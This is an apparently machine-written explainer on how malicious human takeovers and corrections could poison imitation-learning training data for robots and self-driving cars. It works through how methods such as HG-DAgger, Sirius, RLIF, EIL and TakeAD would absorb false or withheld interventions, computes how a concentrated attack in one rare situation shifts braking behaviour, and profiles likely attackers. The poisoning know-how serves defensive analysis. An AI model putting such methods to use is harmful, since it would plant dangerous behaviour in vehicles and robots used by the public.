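# Malicious takeovers and corrections as poisoned training data for robots and self-driving vehicles

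## How do takeovers and corrections become training data?

Many robots and driver-assistance systems learn by imitation, which means engineers record what people do and train a model to do the same. Some of the most useful recordings come from moments when a person takes over from a machine that was acting on its own. For example, a driver turns the wheel because the car is heading for a kerb, or a worker uses a joystick to free a robot arm that has jammed a half-folded box. The manufacturer assumes that the person knew better than the machine, so it trains the next version of the software on the recording and sends that version out to the machines. If someone took over to teach the machine something harmful, that recording would go through the same process. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack on a working fleet, so any estimate of the danger has to start from how the learning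 works.

A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot or vehicle senses to what it does next. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a whole task, as an example to copy. In a takeover, a person takes control from a running policy. The actions the person then performs are the correction, and the takeover and correction together make an intervention. An operator is anyone whose interventions are recorded, from a private driver to a paid data-collection worker.

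### Learning by copying

The simplest way to train a policy from people is behaviour cloning, which treats driving or folding laundry as an ordinary prediction problem. Each training example pairs an observation with the action a person took at that moment, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used it to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart. Their policy took in the colours of a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and put out a steering value between −1 and 1, five times a second. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss, meaning the number that training tries to make small, was the average squared gap between the policy's steering and the human's:

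loss = (1/n) Σ (policy's steering in frame i − human's steering in frame i)²

That formula measures only how closely the policy matches the human's action, so a policy that copies a swerve off the track gets the same low loss as one that copies a clean turn. Newer robot policies predict whole sequences of arm movements and use more elaborate losses, but they are still trained to match what the person did.

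A system that learns by copying a skilled person may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, a well-known weakness of this kind of training. In the late 1980s, a project called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) trained a network to steer from images of the road. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg recount in *DART* (2017) that the car would drift to the side and fail to recover. The people who supplied the data had always driven down the middle, so the network had no examples of what to do at the edge. One small error put the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where it was more likely to make another, larger error.

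Researchers call this compounding error. If a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its teacher visited, then in the worst case it will average up to T²ε more mistakes than the teacher over a task of T steps. T is squared because the policy can slip at any of the T steps, and a single slip can spoil all the steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, or twenty seconds of kart driving, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average without compounding and up to 10 with it.

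The theoretical results are worse for machines with continuous controls, such as steering angles or joint positions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out small disturbances on its own. Their simulations suggest that two current practices in robot learning reduce the problem. One is predicting several actions at once, and the other is using diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise. Sufficiently varied expert data also helps.

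### DAgger and the human gate

Ross and his co-authors attacked the problem through the data. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the teacher's advice in the places where the learner actually ends up:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones. In some versions the expert shares control during the early rounds.
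3. Obtain the expert's action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a fresh policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

The kart track floats in space, so a driver can fall off it. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds it produced a policy that never fell off.

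The accompanying guarantee deserves a close look, because it shows where the expert's honesty enters. In simplified form, Ross and colleagues proved that the best policy DAgger finds satisfies

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the error in the states the learners themselves visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover quickly from a slip, u stays small and the penalty grows in proportion to T instead of T². But the expert's own cost sits on the right-hand side, and the theorem puts no ceiling on it. An expert who drives badly on purpose gets the same promise of close imitation.

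DAgger is also awkward for people, who must name the right action while someone or something else is driving. Laskey and his colleagues had supervisors mark afterwards what a robot should have done, and most found it very hard. In their study with ten participants, behaviour cloning beat DAgger. When people instead share control in real time, the controls seem to lag, and people overcorrect.

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets a person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the human expert thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes uninterrupted control, brings the vehicle back to safety and hands control back. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) represents this as a gate that equals 1 outside a "permitted set" of safe states and 0 inside it. The set is defined as the states the expert judges to be safe, and the algorithm does not check that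 judgment independently.

The HG-DAgger paper tested its method on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. Every method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then trained on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. A driver took over by turning an auxiliary wheel and gave control back with a button, while a safety driver watched. In the road tests, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The paper warns that so little driving carries limited statistical weight, but its larger simulated tests also favored HG-DAgger.

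Letting a person decide when to take over changes what the data contain. Under DAgger, the expert labels every state in the collected runs. Under HG-DAgger, a state the policy reaches gets a label only if the person chose to take over there, so the same person selects the states and labels them. Kelly and colleagues also measured how much an ensemble of networks disagreed at the instant of each takeover. They averaged the last quarter of those readings to set a danger threshold for the finished policy, so the operator's decisions about when to step in also affect the system's estimate of its own risk.

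Corrections are valuable because they cover situations where few other examples exist. For the same reason, a false correction would have few genuine examples to offset it, though this is an inference and the experiments did not measure it.

Current systems still build on both methods. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trace later systems that reweight interventions, penalise them or feed them to reinforcement learning back to DAgger and HG-DAgger, and build their own on one of these, HIL-SERL. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model for folding clothes, uses the human gate almost unchanged and keeps only the stretches under human control. It also treats a falling intervention rate as a sign that the policy needs less new data. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) calls intervention data "crucial" for a box-folding task. The team keeps the whole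 run, with human control making up about 30% of the first round, because that mixture worked better than interventions alone.

Some groups are automating part of the operator's job. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that scores the robot's progress to determine when to request help. The operator no longer chooses when to intervene but still supplies the corrective actions.

### From the pedal to the next version

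*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how takeovers become training data for production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers supervise the system as it drives. When one of them takes over, the car automatically saves the sensor readings, the model's plans and the driver's response from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Danger is only one reason for taking over. Navigation accounts for 35.8% of the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

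The pipeline then discards recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, leaving 11,162 takeovers and about four million frames. An intact recording of a pointless takeover still passes this filter.

Labelling takes more thought, because drivers often react late and sometimes react when the car's plan was fine. The method uses what the driver does after the takeover as an example to follow. For the six seconds before the takeover, it assembles alternatives to the path the car took: the driver's correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, the model's own 32 plans, and random variations on them. A second model, trained on expert driving and the takeover logs, scores these candidates. If the best one beats the recorded path by a set margin, it becomes the new target. This happened for about a third of the targets in a sample of training batches.

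Training then adjusts only the parts of the network that propose and choose paths. Ren and colleagues tested the new model in scenes reconstructed from takeover logs they had held back, with automated checks for collisions and other failures. It succeeded in 81.60% of the scenes, compared with 70.87% for the deployed model and 75.30% for a model trained simply to imitate the logs. They point to over-the-air updates, which already deliver other software to cars, as the way to release it.

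A robot fleet can learn from corrections faster. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), operators watch several robots that share one policy, and they take over when needed. The system stores successful runs and flags every frame as human or machine. It trains only on stretches, typically a second long, in which every action came from the human, and it skips the first moments of each takeover, when people hesitate or jerk the controls. A further filter ignores the examples in each training batch that fit the current policy worst. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cautions that a poor fit is not in itself evidence that the human was wrong. While collection continues, the system sends updated weights at regular intervals to the servers that compute the robots' actions, so a correction on one robot can influence the others within the same training run.

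In that system, human corrections are only the first stage. After that, the fleet of up to 96 robots learns from its own successful runs, while people reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

### The good-faith assumption

Engineers know that operators make mistakes, as the filters above show, but they often give corrections special treatment. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that makes espresso and folds laundry. Their method estimates whether each recorded action improved the robot's prospects and marks it positive or negative. The finished robot then acts in the "positive" mode. The method marks all human corrections positive without using the estimate. The researchers call this reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions", but elsewhere in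 the paper they concede that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

Other papers have also adopted this rule. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, applies it regardless of an action's estimated benefit, and *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for desktop tasks, always marks human-controlled stretches as positive.

Some driving research avoids the problem by using a program as the expert instead of a person. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based program with perfect information about the simulator, partly because its behaviour is consistent, and *TakeAD* (2025) used the same kind of expert. Good results with such an expert show that takeover data can improve a policy, but not how well the method works when the expert is malicious.

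Training on takeovers and corrections assumes that the operator is competent and wants the policy to improve. Filters for late reactions and clumsy joystick work make the training less dependent on the operator's competence, but it still depends on the operator's good intent.

Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies deliberate attacks on learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out its terminology. Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only in the presence of a cue the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. For example, a car with a backdoor might drive normally except behind a lorry with a certain logo. A malicious intervention, then, is one that an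 operator makes, or deliberately withholds, to teach the policy wrong behaviour.

Intent distinguishes a malicious correction from a mistake or a personal preference, but driving logs don't record intent. Suppose three drivers each brake hard under a bridge on an empty road. The first may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The second prefers to go slowly under bridges, which is harmless in one car but a nuisance if a whole fleet learns to do it. The third wants every car with this software to brake under bridges. The sensor readings and pedal trace could be identical in all three cases.

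Mistakes, preferences and sabotage may become distinguishable over many interventions. Ren and her co-authors could improve on late corrections because the error has a known direction, so moving the manoeuvre earlier tends to fix it. Preferences tend to be stable in one person and differ between people. A saboteur doesn't have to follow either pattern, and one who knows how the filters work can choose actions that pass them.

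## What does a malicious takeover tell the learner?

A self-driving car rounds a bend and begins to brake for a road worker holding up a stop sign. The driver takes over, releases the brake and rolls past the worker, who steps back. The driver then hands control back to the car. No one is hurt, and the log is completely accurate. What the next version of the software learns from this takeover depends on how its training method interprets takeovers, which varies between methods.

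A learner can infer as many as four things from a malicious takeover. It can treat rolling past the sign as an example to copy, and the braking just before the takeover as a mistake. Some methods combine the two and rank rolling past above braking. Some treat the rest of the journey, when the driver left the controls alone, as approval of whatever the car was doing. Researchers designed these methods to learn more from honest operators, and none of them tested a malicious one. Predicting the effect of a false intervention therefore requires working through the training rules by hand, with some help from experiments on random or clumsy interventions.

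### Copying the correction

HG-DAgger copies whatever the operator does while in control, and some newer systems give those actions extra weight. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm do a job such as inserting gears or packing coffee pods, and takes over when the arm struggles. The robot keeps working while the next policy trains on data from earlier rounds.

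Sirius sorts its samples, each of which pairs an observation with an action, into four classes:

- demonstrations, which people record before the robot starts work
- interventions, meaning the operator's actions while in control
- robot actions, which the policy chose for itself
- pre-intervention actions, the last 15 robot actions before each takeover.

Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. Liu and her co-authors reason that the robot was probably already going wrong during those two seconds. They value interventions highly because human time is expensive and because people step in when the robot needs help.

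Each class then gets a weight. If P(c) is the share of the samples that belong to class c, and P*(c) is the share of influence that the designers want the class to have, every sample in the class counts

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

times in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for interventions and to zero for pre-intervention actions. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot actions get whatever remains. In an invented dataset of 10,000 samples, the rule works out like this:

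| Class | Samples | Share of data | Share of training weight | Weight of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot actions | 7,100 | 71% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Pre-intervention actions | 400 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Interventions | 500 | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Experiments support such a steep weight. On two simulated assembly tasks, the success rate was highest when interventions had half the influence and fell when they had more or less. Removing the special treatment of any one class also made the policy worse. Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. A company that evened out the weights to protect itself from saboteurs would probably end up with a worse policy.

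The rule gives a false correction the same weight as a true one. If m of the n intervention samples are malicious, then

attacker's share of training weight = P*(interventions) × m / n

If 25 of the 500 interventions in the table were malicious, they would make up 0.25% of the data but 2.5% of the training weight. The formula doesn't include the total number of samples, so a fleet could record another 100,000 uneventful robot actions without diluting the attack. Only more honest interventions would dilute it, and they become rarer as a policy improves. In the Sirius experiments, the proportion of human control fell from round to round. If there were only 100 interventions and 25 were malicious, the attacker's share of the training weight would be 12.5%.

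Sirius keeps old corrections, which would slow that effect, but its rule for discarding data might help an attacker in another way. Liu and her colleagues compared five ways of discarding data once the memory is full. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions first worked best, and it matched or beat keeping everything while using as little as 15% of the storage. Under that rule, a malicious operator could keep their recordings in memory longer by taking over often.

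In the stop-sign case, Sirius would also give zero weight to the two seconds before the takeover, which contain the car's correct braking. The malicious takeover would therefore remove a good example from the policy's training as well as add a bad one at the same place.

Amin and colleagues label every correction to their espresso-making robot as good. They judge the robot's other actions with a second network, which learns from past runs to predict how many steps remain before success. If a false correction ruined a run, this network could learn that the run had gone badly, but the correction would still be labeled good.

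### Penalising what came before

Another group of methods learns mainly from the timing of a correction and relies little on the correction itself. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid getting into that position than to learn to slam on the brakes.

The method uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions, because an action's value includes the rewards likely to follow it. If each step into the future counts 1% less than the one before, an action that reliably leads to a takeover ten steps later still receives about 90% of the penalty. The policy therefore learns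 to avoid the actions that lead up to a takeover as well as the final mistake.

A robot arm supervised by a real person learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Training took 20 minutes, and the final success rate was 100%.

RLIF can outperform its operator because it doesn't require good corrections, only that people tend to step in when the policy is doing badly. This makes the method more robust to clumsy operators, but it gives a malicious one another way to corrupt its training. Suppose a driver takes over every time the car starts to brake for a hand-held stop sign, then brings it smoothly to a halt a little later. Each correction looks competent, and a reviewer who looked only at the driver's actions would find little to object to, but RLIF penalizes the car's timely braking.

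The RLIF experiments give some idea of how much the timing matters. One simulated expert intervened with a high probability, such as 95%, when its own action looked better than the policy's by a set margin, and rarely otherwise. Another intervened at random. Scores run on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's performance, and these are averages over experts of differing skill:

| Simulated task | Interventions when the policy did badly | Random interventions |
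|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Two-legged walking | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 |

Some drops were larger than the averages. With the weakest walking expert, the score fell from 102.9 to 19.1. Random timing is still a mild test because it penalises good and bad actions alike, whereas a saboteur can penalise only the good ones. The guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove doesn't cover that case, because it requires the operator to be more likely to intervene on a bad action than on a good one.

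Even with honest operators, some of the ways a policy can avoid interventions are useless. For instance, a robot that barely moves might give its supervisor few mistakes to interrupt. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that avoiding interventions doesn't by itself determine the right policy, and that some ways of intervening are more informative than others. An attacker could exploit this by using takeovers to rule out the good policies and leave the bad ones.

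Rewarding the task itself narrows the choice. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), designed for operators whose timing is inconsistent, gives the robot +10 for finishing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before an intervention. In the real-world tests, all remaining steps get −0.05, which penalizes slowness too.

Ignoring those time penalties and the discount on later rewards, a robot that finishes after one takeover earns 9 and a robot that gives up earns 0. One false takeover could lead the robot to finish in a different way, but would not make failure the better choice. That would take more than ten takeovers in a run, which is theoretically possible because the longest simulated task allowed up to 15.

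The protection depends on who or what awards the +10 for success. The real robots in the GAINS experiments used a classifier trained to recognise success, but Zhang and colleagues note that a human operator can also supply the reward. A saboteur who can both take over and declare a run a failure controls both parts of the score.

GAINS also chooses its actions cautiously during training. It predicts a range of outcomes for each candidate action and compares actions by the average of their worse outcomes (the lowest 70% in one illustrated setting). If false takeovers spoil 10% of visits, those outcomes make up about 14% of that average. This caution makes the robot safer with honest supervisors, but it also gives occasional sabotage slightly more influence than its frequency would suggest.

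### Ranking the correction above the policy's action

A takeover also lets the learner compare what the person did with what the policy would have done, because the log can hold both. *TakeAD* uses this comparison after ordinary imitation learning, with a driving program called PDM-Lite as the expert.

The expert program runs in the background while the learned policy drives, on types of route where the policy does poorly. It takes over if it detects a risk of collision, or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each takeover lasts two seconds, and the system records the sensor data and both sets of controls. People then inspect the recordings and remove the few in which the expert collides, leaves the route or gets stuck. The first round produced 8,596 samples, and each of the next four produced about 6,000.

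Training has two stages. In the DAgger stage, the policy imitates the expert on a mixture of the original demonstrations and every takeover so far. In the preference stage, it sees only takeovers from the current round. For each one, training compares the expert's action with the action that the policy currently considers most likely, using this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log π(expert's action) − β log π(policy's top action) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

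Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an action, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants β and γ are both 0.1. Whether or not the expert was right, the loss shrinks as the expert's action gains probability relative to the policy's most probable action. When the two are the same action, the loss reaches zero and the training pressure stops.

After several rounds, the policy's driving score on a set of 220 test routes rose from 61.82 to 71.39, and the share of routes it completed successfully rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. In a separate comparison of the training stages, copying alone brought the success rate to 29.82%, preference training alone to 33.18%, and both together to 34.88%. According to *TakeAD*, copying gave a weak result because it makes the expert's action more likely without suppressing the wrong one.

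A malicious expert would turn that strength into a weakness. In the stop-sign case, copying would add an example of rolling past the sign, and the preference loss would also lower the probability of braking, the correct action. A false correction stays in the copying data for every later round, while the preference stage uses it only in the round when it was collected.

The inspection would be unlikely to help here, because the driver who rolls past the road worker doesn't collide with anything, leave the route or get stuck. TakeAD's fixed triggers limit when its program can take over, but a human driver can take over at any time and for any reason.

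Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get more comparisons out of each takeover. Their system predicts where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and shows the prediction to the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over, the system treats the supervisor's action as better at the next few predicted positions too (four in driving). One takeover therefore produces labels for several positions the car never reached.

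Spreading each correction to predicted positions makes training very efficient with a good supervisor. A real person trained a simulated car to a 76% success rate in 12 minutes, controlling it for 2,900 of 10,000 steps. But a false correction would spread in the same way as a true one.

Cai and colleagues also tested their method with meaningless comparisons, this time using a trained program as the expert. The intact method succeeded in 81% of test drives. Replacing the preferred actions with random ones lowered the success rate to 45%, and replacing the rejected actions with random ones lowered it to 38%. The labels were random throughout the preference data, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a few false labels that an attacker has aimed at one situation. It does show that the learner needs both the preferred and the rejected actions to be sound. Cai and colleagues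 list as a limitation their assumption that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best action. Their performance guarantee, like the one for DAgger, is stated as a distance from the human's own performance.

Even honest people often make corrections that are no better than the robot's own action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and a reference measure scored each correction against the action the robot would have taken. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A rule that always ranks the person's action above the robot's would therefore have been wrong in roughly a third to a half of cases.

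One remedy is to let the ranking count for less when the evidence disagrees with it. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, train a robot arm with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the preference in each situation. A separate network, the critic, estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The gate's target is

target = σ(critic's value for the human action − critic's value for the policy's action)

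so it falls when the policy's own action looks as good as the human's or better. This helped with corrections that were safe but not very useful. In a task that involved moving a sandbag, Mo and her co-authors had the operator move the arm to a safe area instead of back towards the desired path. The success rate of a rival method that relied more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%, while theirs fell from 68% to 52%.

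The gate would give less protection against a harmful correction, because its formula limits how much it can weaken one. A successful run earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the critic's values should stay roughly between 0 and 1. The difference between two values then lies between −1 and 1, and the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a correction that the critic rated as disastrous would keep more than a third of the strength of an excellent one. The critic's separate training on task rewards would have to counteract this remaining influence. Mo and colleagues found this training essential, since without it the success rate on their simplest task dropped from 100% to 34%.

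### Taking silence as approval

People also influence training when they do nothing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, start from the idea that a supervisor has some notion of "good enough" and leaves the robot alone as long as it meets that standard. The method, EIL for short, learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Three constraints shape the cost:

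- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the steps that the supervisor let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a correction, where a is the supervisor's action and a′ is any alternative.

The researchers set B, the line between acceptable and unacceptable, at 0. Training penalises the policy in proportion to how far it breaks each constraint.

EIL was tested on a model car, a tenth of full size, that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad. To learn a right turn without collisions, the car needed 1,120 samples, with a person in control for 311 of them. HG-DAgger needed only 560 samples, with a person in control for 223, but its car weaved jerkily because the method had learned mostly from emergency recoveries. The EIL car had learned normal driving from the approved stretches.

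The simplest way for a saboteur to exploit this rule is to withhold a takeover. In a 70-step run where the car cuts a corner too closely near the end, an honest supervisor would take over, so the last 15 steps would count as bad and the other 55 as acceptable. If a malicious supervisor lets the car continue and it barely makes it through, all 70 steps count as acceptable. The log then contains no strange steering and no takeover to review.

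A malicious supervisor who doesn't take over can approve only what the policy already does, so they can preserve a fault but can't introduce a new manoeuvre. The car also has to avoid an accident that would draw attention to the fault. Withholding takeovers has less influence on other methods. HG-DAgger learns nothing from stretches without a takeover, so the supervisor could only deprive it of a useful correction. Sirius copies these stretches at a reduced weight, and RLIF gives them a reward of 0, which is better than the −1 for a takeover.

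Spencer and his co-authors tested supervisors who were too passive, but these supervisors were passive in every situation. When a simulated expert almost never intervened, the car could not learn. In another experiment, the expert's standards varied between similar scenes, which limited performance because some bad states were labeled good. An attacker could instead correct every fault but one. The policy would then drive well in general and the supervisor would seem conscientious, although nobody has tested this.

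Spencer and colleagues prove that yes-or-no feedback can be enough to learn a policy that stays close to what the supervisor considers acceptable, and they suggest that this feedback could come from presses of an emergency stop button. So a person whose only control is a stop button could mislead a learner, both by pressing it and by not pressing it.

This attack would be weaker if the learner accounted for the effort of taking over when it interpreted silence. *MILE* (2025) models the probability that a person intervenes, which rises as their own action looks better than what they expect from the robot and falls as taking over requires more effort. If taking over is awkward, silence may only mean that the fault wasn't worth the trouble, so the learner should infer less from it. In a car where a touch of the wheel is enough to take over, silence would carry more information, and a false silence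 would do more damage.

### A small attack in a rare situation

An attacker's share of the whole dataset can be a poor guide to the harm. In the earlier example, 25 malicious samples out of 10,000 had 2.5% of the training weight, which sounds tolerable if they are spread over many kinds of driving. Suppose instead that all 25 come from one rare situation, the stop sign just past a bend, and that five honest operators have contributed one sample each from the same situation. The learner then has 30 samples of what to do there, and 83% of them are malicious.

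Say the honest drivers brake at −4 m/s², meaning that the car loses four metres per second of speed every second, and the malicious samples show no braking. A learner that minimises squared error looks for the acceleration a that makes

5(a + 4)² + 25a²

as small as possible. The answer is the average of the 30 samples:

a = (5 × −4 + 25 × 0) / 30 ≈ −0.67 m/s²

From 54 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 28 metres. At 0.67 m/s² it needs about 169 metres.

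Sirius-style weights would not change this result, because all 30 samples are interventions and would get the same tenfold weight. A different loss could make the result worse. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best answer is the median, so the car wouldn't brake at all. A policy that learns the probabilities of different actions, like the one in Sirius, would assign a probability of about 83% to not braking.

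The calculation gives every sample equal weight, assumes that no other data are relevant to the situation, and ignores what the policy might generalise from similar scenes. A real network would have been trained on ordinary stop signs and other obstacles past bends, which might make it more likely to brake. But it might also apply the false lesson to some of those scenes.

Assuming that each honest driver contributes only one sample also favours the attacker. At the Sirius robots' rate, 25 samples take a little over three seconds of control, so the attacker could supply them in a single takeover. If the honest takeovers were just as long, the attacker would need 25 takeovers to reach the same 83%.

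The assumption about other data is the easiest to relax. Suppose the log also holds 70 samples in which the policy itself braked correctly at −4 m/s², with no takeover afterwards. If all 100 samples count equally, the average is −3 m/s², and the car still brakes fairly hard. With the weights from the Sirius table, the average is only −0.97 m/s², because each intervention counts nearly 24 times as much as one of the policy's own actions.

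## Who could make malicious interventions, and has anyone done so?

The Sirius robots record 25 samples in about three seconds, so almost anyone who regularly has the controls could supply 25 false ones. Four groups of operators regularly have the controls. A fifth group, company insiders, may never use them but can change the recordings afterwards. The entries in this table are inferences from what each role involves, and practice will differ between companies.

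| Who | What they control | How much data each supplies | Link to identity | Likely reviewer | Plausible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private driver | Wheel and pedals, sometimes a stated reason for the takeover | Very little overall, but perhaps most of the takeovers at one spot | Car and account, though a household may share both | Automatic filters, and engineers for a small sample | Prank, grudge, wish to change how cars behave on one street |
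| Employed safety driver | Wheel and pedals for whole shifts | A lot | Employment records and shift rota | Supervisors and engineers | Grudge, fear of losing the job, payment by a rival |
| Remote operator | One or several machines | A lot, possibly across a fleet | Login, which someone else could use | Shift supervisor, or whoever marks runs as successes | Same as for safety drivers |
| Contract data-collection worker | Whole demonstrations and often the scene | A large share of one task | Firm in a training centre, looser for people recording at home | Quality checkers at the contractor or the buyer | Resentment, payment by a rival |
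| Insider | Logs, labels, filters or training code | Potentially everything | Staff account, unless they can also alter the access records | Colleagues, if changes need a second approval | Grudge, internal rivalry, espionage |

### Private drivers

Tesla's customers show how large the first group can get. They supervise Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while the owner watches the road. Tesla reported 1.28 million active FSD subscriptions for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.48 million for the second. Stumpf, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, put the October figure at 1.74 million. That total includes people who bought the software outright, and Stumpf estimates that about 875,000 pay the $99 monthly fee.

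In late April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers to give a reason for every takeover. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, the question used to vanish from the touchscreen after a few seconds if the driver ignored it. Now it stays until the driver taps an answer or records a voice message, even if the car is in park. The first version offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Drivers pointed out that they had no good way to report a bad route, and Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation". The current answers are Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical.

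A later revision shrank the prompt so that drivers could use the rest of the screen and answer when they were ready. That is probably safer than asking during an emergency, but it means some answers come from memory.

Electrek reports far fewer subscribers, nearly half a million, probably because it defines them differently. The article also cites annual revenue of $546 million, which at $99 a month would come from about 460,000 people, so its figure seems to leave out everyone who made a one-time payment.

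How Tesla uses the answers is less clear. The company did not announce the change and only added it to the release notes afterwards. The reporter, Fred Lambert, writes that sorted takeovers give Tesla a "cleaner training signal", but his article quotes no Tesla statement to support this. Tesla might train its policy directly on the takeovers, or it might use the answers to find faults for engineers to investigate. Lambert says that some of the situations he had flagged over the years improved in later updates, which could have happened with either use, or without his reports.

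If Tesla does train on takeovers, the prompt could help make up for the lack of recorded intent in driving logs, but only when drivers answer honestly. Of the three drivers who brake under a bridge, the one who prefers to go slowly would tap "Preference", and the one who mistook a shadow for an obstacle might tap "Critical". The saboteur can choose whichever label best serves the attack, including "Critical". The prompt also doesn't help when a saboteur withholds a takeover, because it appears only after a driver has taken control.

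Honest drivers also give false answers. Several told Lambert that the categories often don't fit, so they tap anything to clear the screen. Others press the microphone button twice, which sends an empty voice message. Electrek doesn't say how common this is, but even a modest number of random answers could outnumber the correct ones in a rare category. If 20 of 1,000 takeovers were truly critical and one driver in ten tapped at random, the careful drivers would report 18 critical takeovers, while the random tappers would press "Critical" about 25 times, almost always wrongly. More than half of the "critical" labels would then be wrong even without sabotage, which would make a saboteur's false label hard to spot.

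One driver among 1.74 million subscriptions has almost no influence on the average. The influence on a particular place could be much greater, because honest drivers have little reason to take over where the car drives well. A commuter who passes a bend the car handles well twice a day on 230 working days could take over there 460 times a year, and might supply nearly all the takeovers at that bend. The attack would still fail if the company trained on a small selection of takeovers that happened to leave these out, or if it noticed that they all came from one car.

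Noticing that many interventions came from one driver depends on keeping the car's identity with the recordings. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) describes the voice messages as anonymous. If the driving data were anonymous too, an engineer could not easily tell twenty worried drivers from one malicious driver who intervened twenty times. Anonymity protects customers' privacy, so a company can't simply remove it.

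Private drivers who wanted to poison the training data would have to sit in the car while teaching it to do something dangerous. They would also need another car and another subscription for each extra identity, unless they could persuade other owners to join in. Their most believable motive may be a mild one, such as wanting less traffic outside their house. A driver could take over whenever the car tries to turn into their street, tap "Navigation", and hope that future versions go another way. This is a malicious intervention if the driver knows that the route is fine, though many people would hesitate to call it sabotage.

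### Safety drivers and the Waymo case

A safety driver is paid to supervise a vehicle for whole shifts, so has many more chances to intervene. Ren and colleagues had 11,162 takeovers left after filtering. If a driver added ten false takeovers a day for 20 working days, they would make up just under 2% of a collection that size. The driver could also concentrate them at one type of junction, where they would make up a much larger share of the takeovers.

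A safety driver's employer knows who was driving and can compare that person's record with those of colleagues on the same route. That makes repeated sabotage riskier for a safety driver than for a customer. But takeovers are part of the job, so a high number of them may look like diligence. Safety drivers also have a motive that customers lack, because they are no longer needed once the car can drive without takeovers. A driver who wants to keep the job could take over a little too often without wishing anyone harm.

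In early 2020, police in Tempe, Arizona, arrested a former Waymo driver on suspicion of deliberately causing a crash with one of the company's vans. He had supervised vehicles for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to AP, video from two Waymo vehicles showed him pulling in front of them and braking hard, apparently to make them rear-end his car. Police said he admitted to "brake-checking" the van that hit him. The van's driver was treated in hospital for minor injuries and asthma complications.

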